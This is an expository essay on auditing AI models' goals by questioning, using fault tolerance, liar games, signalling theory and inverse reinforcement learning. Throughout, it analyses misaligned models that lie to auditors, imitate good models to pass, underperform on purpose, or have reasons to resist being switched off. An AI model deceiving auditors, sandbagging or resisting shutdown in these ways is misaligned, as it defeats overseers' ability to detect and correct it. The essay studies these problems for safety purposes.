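A questioner who needs *f* + 1 matching reports may wait forever if too few agents saw what happened. If 2*f* + 1 agents saw it, at least *f* + 1 of them are sound and can report it truthfully, while the liars, who number at most *f*, are too few to establish a false claim. The 2*f* + 1 threshold also appears in the Firing Rebels problem, which Fruzsa analyses. In this problem, all sound agents must eventually "fire" if at least 2*f* + 1 agents learn that a start signal reached a sound agent, and none may fire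 if no sound agent received the signal.

### Copies that share a fault

An AI auditor cannot safely apply the rule by asking several copies of a model and accepting an answer if they agree, because copies with the same weights may share a fault. If training has given one copy a tendency to lie about a subject, the others have it too, so any number of matching reports from them counts as only one. Among three copies, either none or all are liars on that subject, so the auditor cannot assume that at most two are faulty.

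Agreement among models can be much weaker evidence when they share faults. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of carrying a fault that makes it give a particular false answer. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three carry it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the models are copies and the fault lies in their weights, the chance is still one in ten. Separate models may fall in between, for instance if their developers trained them on similar data or trained one on the other's answers. Keeping the copies from communicating is useful for other purposes but does not solve this problem, because they can tell the same lie without coordinating. Asking several copies does help against faults that affect them separately, such as random slips or a corrupted message.

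Internal states raise a further difficulty because a respondent may be the only direct witness to its own goal, whereas many agents can witness a start signal. Other agents can report on the goal only if they have evidence of their own. A copy of the respondent might have such evidence, since it could examine its own goal and infer that the original has the same one. But it has this evidence because it shares the original's weights, so it may also share the original's fault.

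### Agents that test one another

In 1967 the engineers Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien studied computers made of units that can test each other. A sound unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, but a faulty unit may report anything. An outside observer sees all the reports and has to work out which units are faulty.

An observer can be sure of identifying the faulty units only if a majority of the units are sound. Suppose there are six units, of which up to three may be faulty, in two groups of three, X and Y. Every unit reports that its own group is sound and the other group is faulty. The observer would get the same reports whether X or Y were the faulty group, so the reports can't settle which one it is.

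If the units in X are sound and those in Y are faulty, X's reports must be correct and Y's are lies, which the rules allow. If the roles are reversed, Y's reports are correct and X's are lies. Both situations produce the same reports, so the observer cannot tell them apart. The argument works for any two groups of equal size. The observer is no better off if faulty units can outnumber sound ones, because the numbers could still be equal.

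The observer can identify the faulty units if a majority are sound. Suppose there are 2*f* + 1 units, at most *f* are faulty, and each unit tests all the others. At least *f* + 1 units are sound, and each of them reports every faulty unit. Only faulty units can accuse a sound one, so a sound unit receives at most *f* accusations. A unit is therefore faulty exactly when more than *f* others accuse it.

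The observer in this problem can trust its own records, and all the reports reach it unaltered. When agents instead have to agree among themselves by sending messages, faulty ones can tell different agents different things. A simple majority of non-faulty agents is then not enough. According to Schlögl and Schmid, consensus requires at least 3*f* + 1 agents, where *f* is the maximum number that may be faulty.

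The swap also applies to AI models that assess each other. If half of them might share a fault, each half could rate its own members sound and the rest faulty. An auditor could not tell from these verdicts alone which half to believe, and would need outside evidence, such as one model known to be sound.

### Twenty Questions with lies

A single respondent can also be a useful source if there is a limit on how often it lies. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game of this kind in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam raised the problem again in his 1976 autobiography. One player thinks of a whole number from one to a million, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Without lies, twenty questions are enough, because twenty answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences. The problem is to find how many questions are necessary if the respondent may lie once.

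An obvious method is to ask every question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ. This takes at most 41 questions, because the answers can differ only once, but far fewer are enough. Suppose the questioner asks *q* questions. For each number, the respondent can answer in *q* + 1 ways, by telling the truth throughout or by lying in reply to any one of the *q* questions. The questioner can be sure of the number only if no two numbers could give the same transcript. This requires at least 1,000,000 × (*q* + 1) different transcripts, and *q* yes-or-no answers allow only 2^*q*. So 24 questions are too few, because they would require 25 million transcripts and fewer than 17 million exist. With 25 questions, 26 million are required and more than 33 million exist. The mathematician Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are indeed enough, which is only five more than the questioner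 would need if the respondent could not lie.

In 1992 Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler considered a respondent who may lie in a fixed fraction *r* of its answers. They found three thresholds for *r*, depending on the rules.

| How the limit on lies works | Threshold for *r* |
|---|---|
| At every point in the game, at most a fraction *r* of the answers so far are lies | 1/2 |
| Only the total at the end counts, and the questioner can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers | 1/3 |
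| Only the total at the end counts, and the respondent sees all the questions before answering any | 1/4 |

Below the threshold, the questioner can always find the right possibility, and the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Above it, no number of questions guarantees success once there are enough possibilities.

**At every point.** Under the first rule, the respondent's first answer must be true, since a lie would make all its answers so far false. Suppose *r* is a quarter. The questioner can ask the first question once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on, asking each new question one more time than the total number of questions before it. The limit on lies then guarantees that most of the answers to each question are true. This method needs more than a million questions to find a number up to a million, whereas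 Spencer and Winkler's needs only a multiple of twenty.

If *r* is one half, the questioner cannot always identify the actual possibility, even among three. The respondent's first answer can fit two of them, say X and Y. On later questions that separate X from Y, the respondent can alternate between answers that fit X and answers that fit Y. Whichever is actual, no more than half the answers have been lies at any point, so the questioner can continue forever without finding out which it is.

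If only the total number of lies is limited, the respondent can lie whenever that does the most harm. Suppose it may lie in up to a third of its answers, say three out of nine, and there are three possibilities, X, Y and Z. Any yes-or-no question has an answer that fits at least two of them. The respondent always gives such an answer, so each answer would be a lie under at most one possibility. If these answers never rule out any of the three, the questioner has failed to find out which is true.

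Suppose instead that Z is the first to drop out, because it would require a fourth lie. At least four of the nine answers were then lies for Z and true for both X and Y. This leaves at most five answers that can be lies for X or Y. The respondent is allowed three lies for each, or six altogether, so it can choose the remaining answers to keep both X and Y possible to the end.

When the questioner fixes the questions in advance and the respondent sees them all before answering, each possibility corresponds to a list of true answers. The respondent can make two possibilities indistinguishable by taking the questions on which their lists differ and answering half as if one possibility were actual and half as if the other were. The questioner therefore wants every two lists to differ on as many questions as possible. But a yes-or-no question separates the most pairs of possibilities when the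 true answer is "yes" for half the possibilities, and even then it separates only slightly more than half of the pairs. With many possibilities, some two lists must therefore differ on little more than half the questions. The respondent can confuse those two possibilities by lying on half of the questions where their lists differ, which is about a quarter of all the questions. If the respondent lies on less than a quarter, the questioner can still find the truth by using an error-correcting code, the method engineers use to protect data against transmission errors.

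An interview with follow-up questions can tolerate a higher proportion of lies than a fixed questionnaire. But in both cases, the questioner must know the maximum proportion of lies from a source other than the answers. A model that lies whenever someone asks about its goal will exceed any such limit if the auditor asks about nothing else. Adding harmless questions would lower the proportion of lies, but the answers about the goal would still be false.

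### Liars who follow a known rule

A respondent that *always* lies can be as informative as an honest one. In the puzzles the logician Raymond Smullyan popularized, every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who says only true things, or a knave, who says only false things. Suppose an inhabitant has either goal A or goal B, and the questioner doesn't know which goal it has or whether it is a knight or a knave.

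| Possibility | "Is your goal A?" | "Is two plus two four?" | "If I asked you whether your goal is A, would you say yes?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, goal A | yes | yes | yes |
| Knight, goal B | no | yes | no |
| Knave, goal A | no | no | yes |
| Knave, goal B | yes | no | no |

The first question alone does not reveal the goal, because a knave with goal B gives the same reply as a knight with goal A. The second question reveals the type, so the two together reveal both type and goal. The third question reveals the goal on its own. A knave with goal A would say "no" if asked directly, so the true answer to the third question is "no". The knave lies about this too and says "yes", as a knight with goal A would.

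A statement can also reveal somebody else's type. Suppose an islander says of herself and her neighbour, "We are both knaves." A knight could not say this, so she is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so her neighbour is a knight. If she could instead be Byzantine, the same reasoning would reveal only her own type. A sound agent would not say "We are both faulty", so she is faulty, but her statement might still be true, and her neighbour could be either sound or faulty.

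*Communication Modalities* generalises hope to such cases with an operator called "creed". The recipient works out what the message would mean from each type of sender. On the island, hearing "φ" tells the questioner that φ is true if the speaker is a knight and false if the speaker is a knave. With a Byzantine sender, it tells the recipient only that φ is true if the sender is not faulty, because a faulty agent's messages follow no rule.

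The knave's answers reveal its goal because they depend on the truth. Scripted B's answers don't depend on the truth, so it could answer "yes" to the third question, just as honest A would. If the auditor has to allow for a script as well as for knights and knaves, a "yes" no longer shows that the goal is A.

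## What can be learned from someone who wants to pass?

So far we have assumed Scripted B, a model with goal B that happens to answer every question as honest A would. Game theory explains why a model might answer that way. If an auditor approves or rejects models after an interview, any model that would benefit from approval has a reason to work out which answers lead to it and give those, whatever its goal.

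Economists call such an exchange a signalling game. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, describes a sender who knows its own type (here, its goal) and sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message and then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, neither could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The receiver knows how each type answers and uses Bayes' rule to interpret the message, so the sender cannot rely on the receiver being naive. An equilibrium is "separating" if different types send different messages, which reveals the type, and "pooling" if all types send the same message, which reveals nothing about the type.

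### When talk is cheap

Talk is "cheap" if sending a message has no direct downside for the sender and the receiver cannot check it. It can still be informative if the two parties want similar things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which a company called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. The table shows what each job is worth to her in two versions of the example.

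| Version | Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | low | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | high | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | low | 2 | 1 |

In version 1, Sally wants the job that suits her, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. In version 2, the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability. She says "my ability is high" either way, so Rayco learns nothing about her ability from her answer.

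*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between. Suppose Sally's ability is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and she would like Rayco to think it is higher than it is by an amount *b*. She does not want to exaggerate further, because she would end up in a job she cannot do. Rayco then cannot rely on a precise figure from her. If Rayco believed the figure she gave, she would add *b* to her true ability, and if Rayco subtracted something to correct for this, she would add that as well.

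Vague claims can still be credible. Let *b* be 0.1, and suppose Sally can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Rayco responds to the average ability in the range she names, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like Rayco to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so she is indifferent between the two claims. If her ability is lower, 0.15 is closer to what she wants him to believe, and if it is higher, 0.65 is closer, so she has no reason to lie.

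The smaller the conflict of interest, the finer the ranges can be. In this example, a *b* of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges, while a *b* of 0.25 or more allows only one, from which Rayco learns nothing.

Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender who would exaggerate each of several qualities separately can still credibly rank them. A job applicant might call both her French and her German excellent, yet have no reason to lie about which is better. An auditor could ask a model which of two skills is stronger, but a model that needs one of them for a harmful plan may have a reason to hide that skill.

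### Why good and bad models give the same answers

An audit that ends in approval or rejection resembles version 2 of Sally's story. Call a model "bad" if it has the harmful goal and "good" otherwise. If both kinds want approval and can give the same answers at no cost, the interview cannot help the auditor decide:

1. Suppose that models give two different sets of answers, and that one set leads to approval more often than the other.
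2. Any model that gives the less successful answers could switch to the more successful ones at no cost.
3. Since every model wants approval, every such model would switch.
4. In equilibrium, all the answers that models actually give therefore lead to approval equally often.

Good and bad models may still differ in ways that do not affect the verdict. A bad model might have a favourite phrase, for instance, but once the auditor starts to reject models for using it, bad models have a reason to drop it. The auditor's difficulty is that a bad model will predictably say what a good model would say, whereas a Byzantine agent might say anything.

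Suppose 5% of models are bad. If the bad models imitate good ones perfectly, as scripted B imitates honest A, a bad model is as likely as a good one to produce any given transcript, so the probability that a model is bad is still 5% after any interview.

Now suppose that bad models imitate good ones imperfectly. Bad models slip in 20% of interviews, perhaps by contradicting themselves, and good models appear to slip in 1%. The auditor can expect the following results among 10,000 models.

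| Result | Bad models | Good models | Probability that such a model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| Clean interview | 400 | 9,405 | 4.1% |

A slip raises the probability that a model is bad from 5% to about 51%, because bad models are twenty times as likely to slip as good ones. A clean interview lowers it only to about 4.1%, because most bad models also get through without slipping. If the auditor rejects every model that slips, 400 of the 500 bad models still pass, and almost half of the rejected models are good.

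The 20% rate at which bad models slip isn't fixed either. Bad models want to pass, so they have a reason to slip less often, and if they get the rate down to 1%, the probability goes back to 5% after either result. An interview stays informative only if something prevents bad models from answering as good ones do, or makes them unwilling to.

### Answers that cost the types differently

Imitation can take more effort than it is worth. In a model that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, employers cannot observe ability but can see who has a degree. Suppose the higher wage for graduates is worth 10 units of effort to any worker, and a degree takes an able worker 6 units and a less able worker 12. Only able workers will then get a degree, so employers can infer ability from it even if graduates learned nothing from the course. If a degree took less able workers only 9 units, they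 would get one too, and employers would learn nothing about ability from it.

In Spence's model the workers choose the signal, whereas in screening the uninformed party designs the options. An insurer, for example, can offer cheap partial cover and expensive full cover, so that safe drivers choose partial cover and risky drivers choose full cover.

Ordinary interview questions do not screen AI models, because a bad model can give harmless-sounding answers as easily as a good one. The auditor would need a request that would set back only a model with goal B, such as helping to build a training method that removes goal B. Such a model will still help if it gains more from approval than it loses by helping, and it may gain a great deal if approval brings the freedom to pursue goal B. It could also do the work badly on purpose. The auditor also has to know which goal to design the request around.

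An aversion to lying would deter only bad models from claiming to have a good goal, because only they would be lying. A bad model would tell the truth if it disliked lying more than it wanted approval. But this aversion is itself an internal state, and a bad model without it would gain by claiming to have it.

### Claims that the questioner can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* says that most theories of direct communication follow either Sobel and Crawford's approach or one in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. The second approach gives a far more hopeful result. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this approach with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can label a box vaguely or not at all, but cannot get away with a false label because buyers can count the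 apples afterwards.

Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box without a label is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the exact number. Economists call this process "unravelling". The seller with the fullest box reveals its contents to stand out, then the seller with the next fullest box does the same, and so on.

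In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not falsify them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium buyers never value his product below what full disclosure would justify. But buyers' estimates are correct on average, so they cannot overvalue some products without undervaluing others. So every product is valued as it would be under full disclosure.

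The proof assumes that buyers can detect when the salesman is holding something back, so, as Milgrom notes, they must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown.

An AI model can prove that it can write a certain program by writing it. Inability is harder to prove. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show how well she plays but cannot prove that she is unable to play better, because she might be playing badly on purpose.

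Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a theory of AI evaluation on this asymmetry. In one of their examples, a designer tests a model's capability and then decides which actions to permit, without knowing how far the model's preferences differ from her own. If more capable models are better aligned, she can do as well as if she knew each model's capability and alignment. She gives more freedom to models that score well, since capable models have no reason to underperform and weak ones cannot fake a high score. If more capable models are worse aligned, she would like to restrict the high scorers, but they can underperform to get the freedom meant for weaker models. Testing is then useless, because the best she can do is permit the same actions to every model.

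Like the claim that one cannot play the piano well, "I have no harmful goal" can be disproved by behaviour but not proved by it. A model that acts on a harmful goal disproves the claim, but a bad model can avoid doing so during the audit. A good model can therefore offer no evidence that a bad model could not also offer. Unravelling never starts, so the auditor cannot treat a lack of proof as a sign of guilt, the way a buyer can treat a missing label on a box as a bad sign.

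Checking part of a report may not reveal that the rest is false. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which a designer knows that a treatment works for 40% of patients and asks an AI which ones. The AI sees an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A misaligned AI could report that it works for nobody in the smaller group and for two thirds of the larger one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows. The designer then treats the entire larger group, and none of those patients benefit.

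### Questions that make lying difficult

A questioner who cannot check any answer may still be able to make a consistent lie hard to construct. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) consider an examiner who wants to accept only people with certain profiles. Some respondents answer honestly. Others will say anything to be accepted, but they do not know which combinations of answers the examiner accepts and have only noticed patterns in the accepted questionnaires.

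A liar of rank 0 notices only the answers that all accepted questionnaires share. A liar of rank 1 also notices when one answer determines another, and a liar of rank *d* notices when up to *d* answers together determine another. The liar then chooses at random among all sets of answers that fit the patterns it noticed.

For example, the examiner may be looking for scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If the questionnaire asks about each field directly, four of the eight possible sets of answers are acceptable, and a rank-0 liar has a 50% chance of success. A rank-1 liar notices that accepted scholars who say "no" to one field always say "yes" to the other two, and so always succeeds.

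The examiner could instead ask about three books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economics and history. Only scholars interested in both of a book's fields know it. Scholars with all three interests know all three books, and those with two interests know exactly one. No single answer now determines another, so the rank-1 liar has to guess among all eight combinations of answers and succeeds half the time. The best questionnaire for these four acceptable profiles has seven questions and reduces the rank-1 liar's chance to a third.

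Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for liars of any fixed rank *d*, the examiner can bring a liar's chance of success close to zero if there are enough acceptable profiles. The examiner needs many questions for which no *d* answers ever determine the answer to another, so that a liar of rank *d* sees no pattern. With *n* acceptable profiles and *m* such questions, at most *n* of the 2^*m* possible sets of answers are acceptable, so the liar's chance is at most *n*/2^*m*. For 20 profiles and 20 questions, that is less than one in 50,000. The choice of questions matters, because in one of their examples an extra question raises a liar's chance from 3/4 to 4/5.

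The result depends on the liar's limitations. A liar whose rank is at least *n* − 1 always passes, and Glazer and Rubinstein call the examiner "helpless" against one who knows the acceptable answers. They add that a liar who could infer the underlying profiles from the questions could probably pass too.

A capable language model can reason in this way. It may have learned what the three books are about, and it can infer what the examiner is looking for and answer as a suitable scholar would. Similarly, a model with goal B can reason about what a model with goal A would say, without having to find patterns in accepted answers. Complex questionnaires are therefore more promising against weaker models, or when a model cannot infer what the auditor wants.

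Another approach relies on the AI's limited memory. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to mix tests with real tasks without telling the AI which are which. If the AI remembers its past imperfectly and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either slips eventually or behaves well to avoid detection.

### When a bad model gains by confessing

In version 1 of Sally's story, Sally admits to low ability because she prefers the job that Rayco then gives her. A bad model might likewise confess if it preferred the outcome of confessing to the expected outcome of lying. For instance, it might have an unusual goal that the auditor could partly satisfy in a safe setting.

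The risk of detection can also make confession attractive. Suppose that approval is worth 10 to every model and rejection 0, and that the auditor rejects all models that slip. With the slip rates from before, the interview is worth 8 on average to a bad model and 9.9 to a good one. If the auditor offers a restricted role worth 9 to any model that confesses, bad models will confess and good ones will take the interview. An offer below 8 would attract nobody, and an offer above 9.9 would lead good models to confess falsely. If bad models learned to slip in only 5% of interviews, the interview would be worth 9.5 to them and they would turn down the offer of 9.

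The auditor must also be able to commit to the rules. Once all bad models confess, only good models are left to slip, so the auditor has no reason to reject the ones that do. But if models expected the auditor to be lenient, lying would be worth 10 and no bad model would confess. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer can make this kind of commitment. They also point out that rewards for AI agents need not cost any money, which could make confessions cheap to buy. (Training a model to confess is a different approach, because it changes how the model answers, not just what it gains by answering.)

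To set the reward, the auditor needs to know what the model values. A restricted role worth 9 to one bad model may be worth 2 to another that can pursue its goal only with full freedom. The auditor could ask each model what it would accept, but a model that expects to gain from its answer has a reason to lie about this too.

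## Can questioning settle what an agent wants?

Suppose that the respondent has no reason to lie about what it values, and that the questioner can observe what it chooses in any situation, or ask what it would choose and get a true answer. If the respondent knows its own goal, it could simply state it. But some agents cannot describe their goals reliably, so the questioner may have to infer the goal from choices, and even a complete record of choices can be consistent with more than one goal.

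### Different goals, same best behaviour

Computer scientists usually represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen to the agent. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation. The best policy earns the most total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning involves searching for a good policy given the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of searching for rewards that would explain a given policy.

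Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a garage. Each minute it can stay where it is or go to the other room, and it always goes to the garage and stays there. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the agent's state (here, the room). A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

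(*P*_π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

*R* lists the reward of each state, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P*_π and *P*ₐ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action *a*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. The inequality means that the agent cannot gain by taking action *a* once and then returning to its policy.

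For the robot, this means only that the garage's reward must be at least as high as the kitchen's. Rewards of 1 for the garage and 0 for the kitchen meet this condition, as do rewards of 100 and 99. Rewards of 0 for both rooms also meet it, because a robot that wants nothing does no worse by going to the garage.

Rewards may also depend on how the robot got to a room. For example, with a discount factor γ of one half, one robot might get a reward for every minute it ends in the garage, while another gets a reward for arriving there and a penalty for leaving.

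| Move | "Presence" reward | "Arrival" reward |
|---|---|---|
| stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| kitchen to garage | 1 | 2 |
| stays in the garage | 1 | 0 |
| garage to kitchen | 0 | −2 |

If the robot starts in the kitchen, goes to the garage and stays, the presence reward gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 2. The arrival reward gives 2 at once and nothing afterwards. Waiting a minute first reduces both totals to 1. If the robot starts in the garage, leaving for a minute lowers its total by 1 under either reward. The two rewards therefore rank all plans the same way.

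This is an example of reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The arrival reward is the presence reward with a potential of 2 for the garage and 0 for the kitchen. Over a whole future, the potential that the robot gains on entering each state cancels when it moves on, so only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards apart from shaping and rescaling may alter the best behaviour in some environment, unless we know more about the environment.

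The difference between presence and arrival doesn't matter as long as the robot only moves between the two rooms. But suppose somebody adds an off switch, and being switched off brings no reward or penalty under either goal. If switched off in the garage, a robot with the presence reward would lose future reward worth 2, so it has a reason to resist, while a robot with the arrival reward would lose nothing. The two rewards would remain equivalent only if the arrival reward also included a penalty of 2 for being switched off in the garage, and the robot's earlier behaviour doesn't show whether it does.

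### What more choices can recover

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity concerns only the units. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes a choice. "Experimental" ambiguity arises because the questioner has not seen the agent in enough environments. For example, a robot that seeks the garage and a robot that avoids the kitchen behave alike in a house with only those two rooms. If we add a hall and lock the garage, only the robot that avoids the kitchen has a reason to go to the hall.

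A questioner who can design any environment can eliminate experimental ambiguity. The robot's choices between pairs of rooms reveal which it values most and least, say the garage most and the kitchen least. The questioner then offers it a choice between staying in the hall for good and a gamble that sends it permanently to the garage with probability *q*, and otherwise to the kitchen. If the robot switches to the gamble when *q* passes 0.7, the hall's reward lies 70% of the way from the kitchen's to the garage's. Each choice halves the range in which the switching point can lie, so ten choices locate it to within a thousandth. The questioner can test many rooms at once, and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of rooms.

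This recovers everything about the rewards except their zero point and scale, which matter only for comparing how strongly two agents want something. But no series of experiments can rule out that an agent wants nothing, because such an agent may choose anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would choose.

An observer who can't choose the agent's environment can make large errors about what it wants. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many ways to infer the rewards from behaviour in a single maze, and even with the best one, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

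Real agents make mistakes, and these can be informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that chooses partly at random but takes better actions more often. If the questioner knows how random the agent is, written λ, the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the alternatives. The rewards that fit a policy π are then exactly those of the form

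*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

where *T* gives the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, the sum runs over all *s*′, and *v* can be any function of the state. The questioner therefore lacks one number per state. For the robot, the reward function consists of four numbers (two actions in each of two rooms), and its behaviour supplies only two.

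The missing numbers are hard to find because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the future it leads to. Observing how an agent with the same reward function acts under two discount factors can separate these reasons. When γ is one half, going from the kitchen to the garage beats waiting by 1 under both the presence reward and the arrival reward. A robot that ignored the future (γ = 0) would gain 1 by going under the presence reward but 2 under the arrival reward, so it would go more reliably under the arrival reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. Their result for environments assumes that the reward for an action stays the same when its consequences change, which is not true of a robot that cares where it ends up.

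*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what various kinds of evidence leave undetermined about an agent's reward function in a fixed environment, even with unlimited data. The table gives four of its results.

| Evidence | What it leaves open about the rewards |
|---|---|
| The best policy | any change that keeps the same actions best |
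| The policy of an agent that takes better actions more often | shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Preferences between gambles on whole futures | scale, shaping that changes every total equally, and rewards for events that cannot be reached |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of events | only rewards for impossible events |

Comparisons of short stretches reveal the most. An honest robot could say whether a minute in the garage is better than nothing, which is true under the presence reward and false under the arrival reward. But this result depends on the respondent's errors following a known pattern exactly. Noisy answers can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones, because the respondent errs less often when the difference in reward is large, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference.

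Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the evidence gives the same result in the intended use. It can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose a button opens door X or door Y with equal probability, and the agent presses it as though pressing were worth 1 on average. Each door may be worth 1 to the agent, or X may be worth 10 and Y −8. If someone rewires the button so that it always opens Y, the agent may be willing to press it or may try hard to avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of outcomes change, evidence of this kind is consistent with any value for the affected actions. Observing the agent with the rewired button would show how it values Y, but the questioner has to think of that test.

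### When the agent's rationality is unknown

These results assume that the agent chooses well or errs in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns *R* into a policy and includes all the agent's skills and biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

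Any reward function fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. A robot that always goes to the garage may want to be there and choose well. It may also want to be in the kitchen and always choose the worst action, or want nothing and go to the garage by rote. Observing the robot in new environments does not settle which is true, because a robot that always minimizes the reward function −*R* behaves the same in every environment as one that always maximizes *R*.

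The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them, and argue that this does not solve the problem:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation that yields the policy. No pair that fits the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
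2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into an absurd pair, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows the policy by rote, or one that wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes. These pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable has to describe the agent's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair is therefore likely to be more complex than the absurd ones.
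4. Two minus signs turn any pair (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* treats every reward function as *p* treats its opposite. The new pair fits the same behaviour and is about as simple, but the agent it describes wants the opposite.

The proofs of the second and fourth steps cover programming languages that can express these operations briefly. The third step is a conjecture, and critics have focused on it. People's biases may be complex, but a program that produces the same behaviour without representing wants and biases could be even longer. If behaviour does arise from wants and biases, the reasonable pair may be the shortest program.

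Critics also say the argument proves too much. One could likewise "explain" the history of the universe by putting it all into the initial conditions and adding laws that do nothing, yet most people think simplicity helps physicists find the real laws. A possible answer is that human brains may contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would then not divide into wants and planning, and we could not use simplicity to separate the two.

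The objection to the third step does not affect the fourth. Suppose the two minus signs add two bits to the program, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. If these are the only two explanations, the one in which the agent has the opposite goal still has a probability of 20%, and observing the agent's behaviour would not lower that probability.

People nevertheless regularly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. If an agent is asked whether it is acting against its own interests, its answer is more behaviour, so interpreting it requires such an assumption too. An agent that always acts against its own goal might also misdescribe that goal.

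This ambiguity matters a great deal to anyone who wants to give the agent what it wants, which according to *preferences as an instinctive stance* is the purpose of attributing preferences to people, though it makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour while its planner stays the same. It also matters if the agent becomes more competent. A robot that wanted to be in the garage would still go there, but one that had been trying and failing to reach the kitchen would now succeed.

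### How beliefs and desires trade off

Even a perfectly rational agent's choices may not separate what it wants from what it believes. Suppose Nell thinks that rain tomorrow has a probability of 1/2, and money is worth twice as much to her if it rains, perhaps because she will need a taxi. Omar thinks the probability is 2/3 and values money equally in either case. Each considers a bet that wins *x* dollars if it rains and loses *y* dollars if it does not. Nell accepts if

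½ × 2*x* − ½ × *y* > 0,

and Omar accepts if

⅔ × *x* − ⅓ × *y* > 0.

Both conditions mean that 2*x* is greater than *y*, so Nell and Omar accept exactly the same bets.

The same is true in general, because an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the probability of each situation by the value of the outcome there. We can multiply the probability of any situation by a positive number and divide the values in it by the same number without changing any choice. If the probabilities no longer add up to one, we can rescale them all, which also changes no choice. Economists call values like Nell's "state-dependent utility". The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive an agent's probabilities from its choices, but those probabilities are unique only if we assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on the situation. In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described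 a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet on her survival than on her death because money would mean little to him without her, so his bets do not show how likely he thinks she is to survive.

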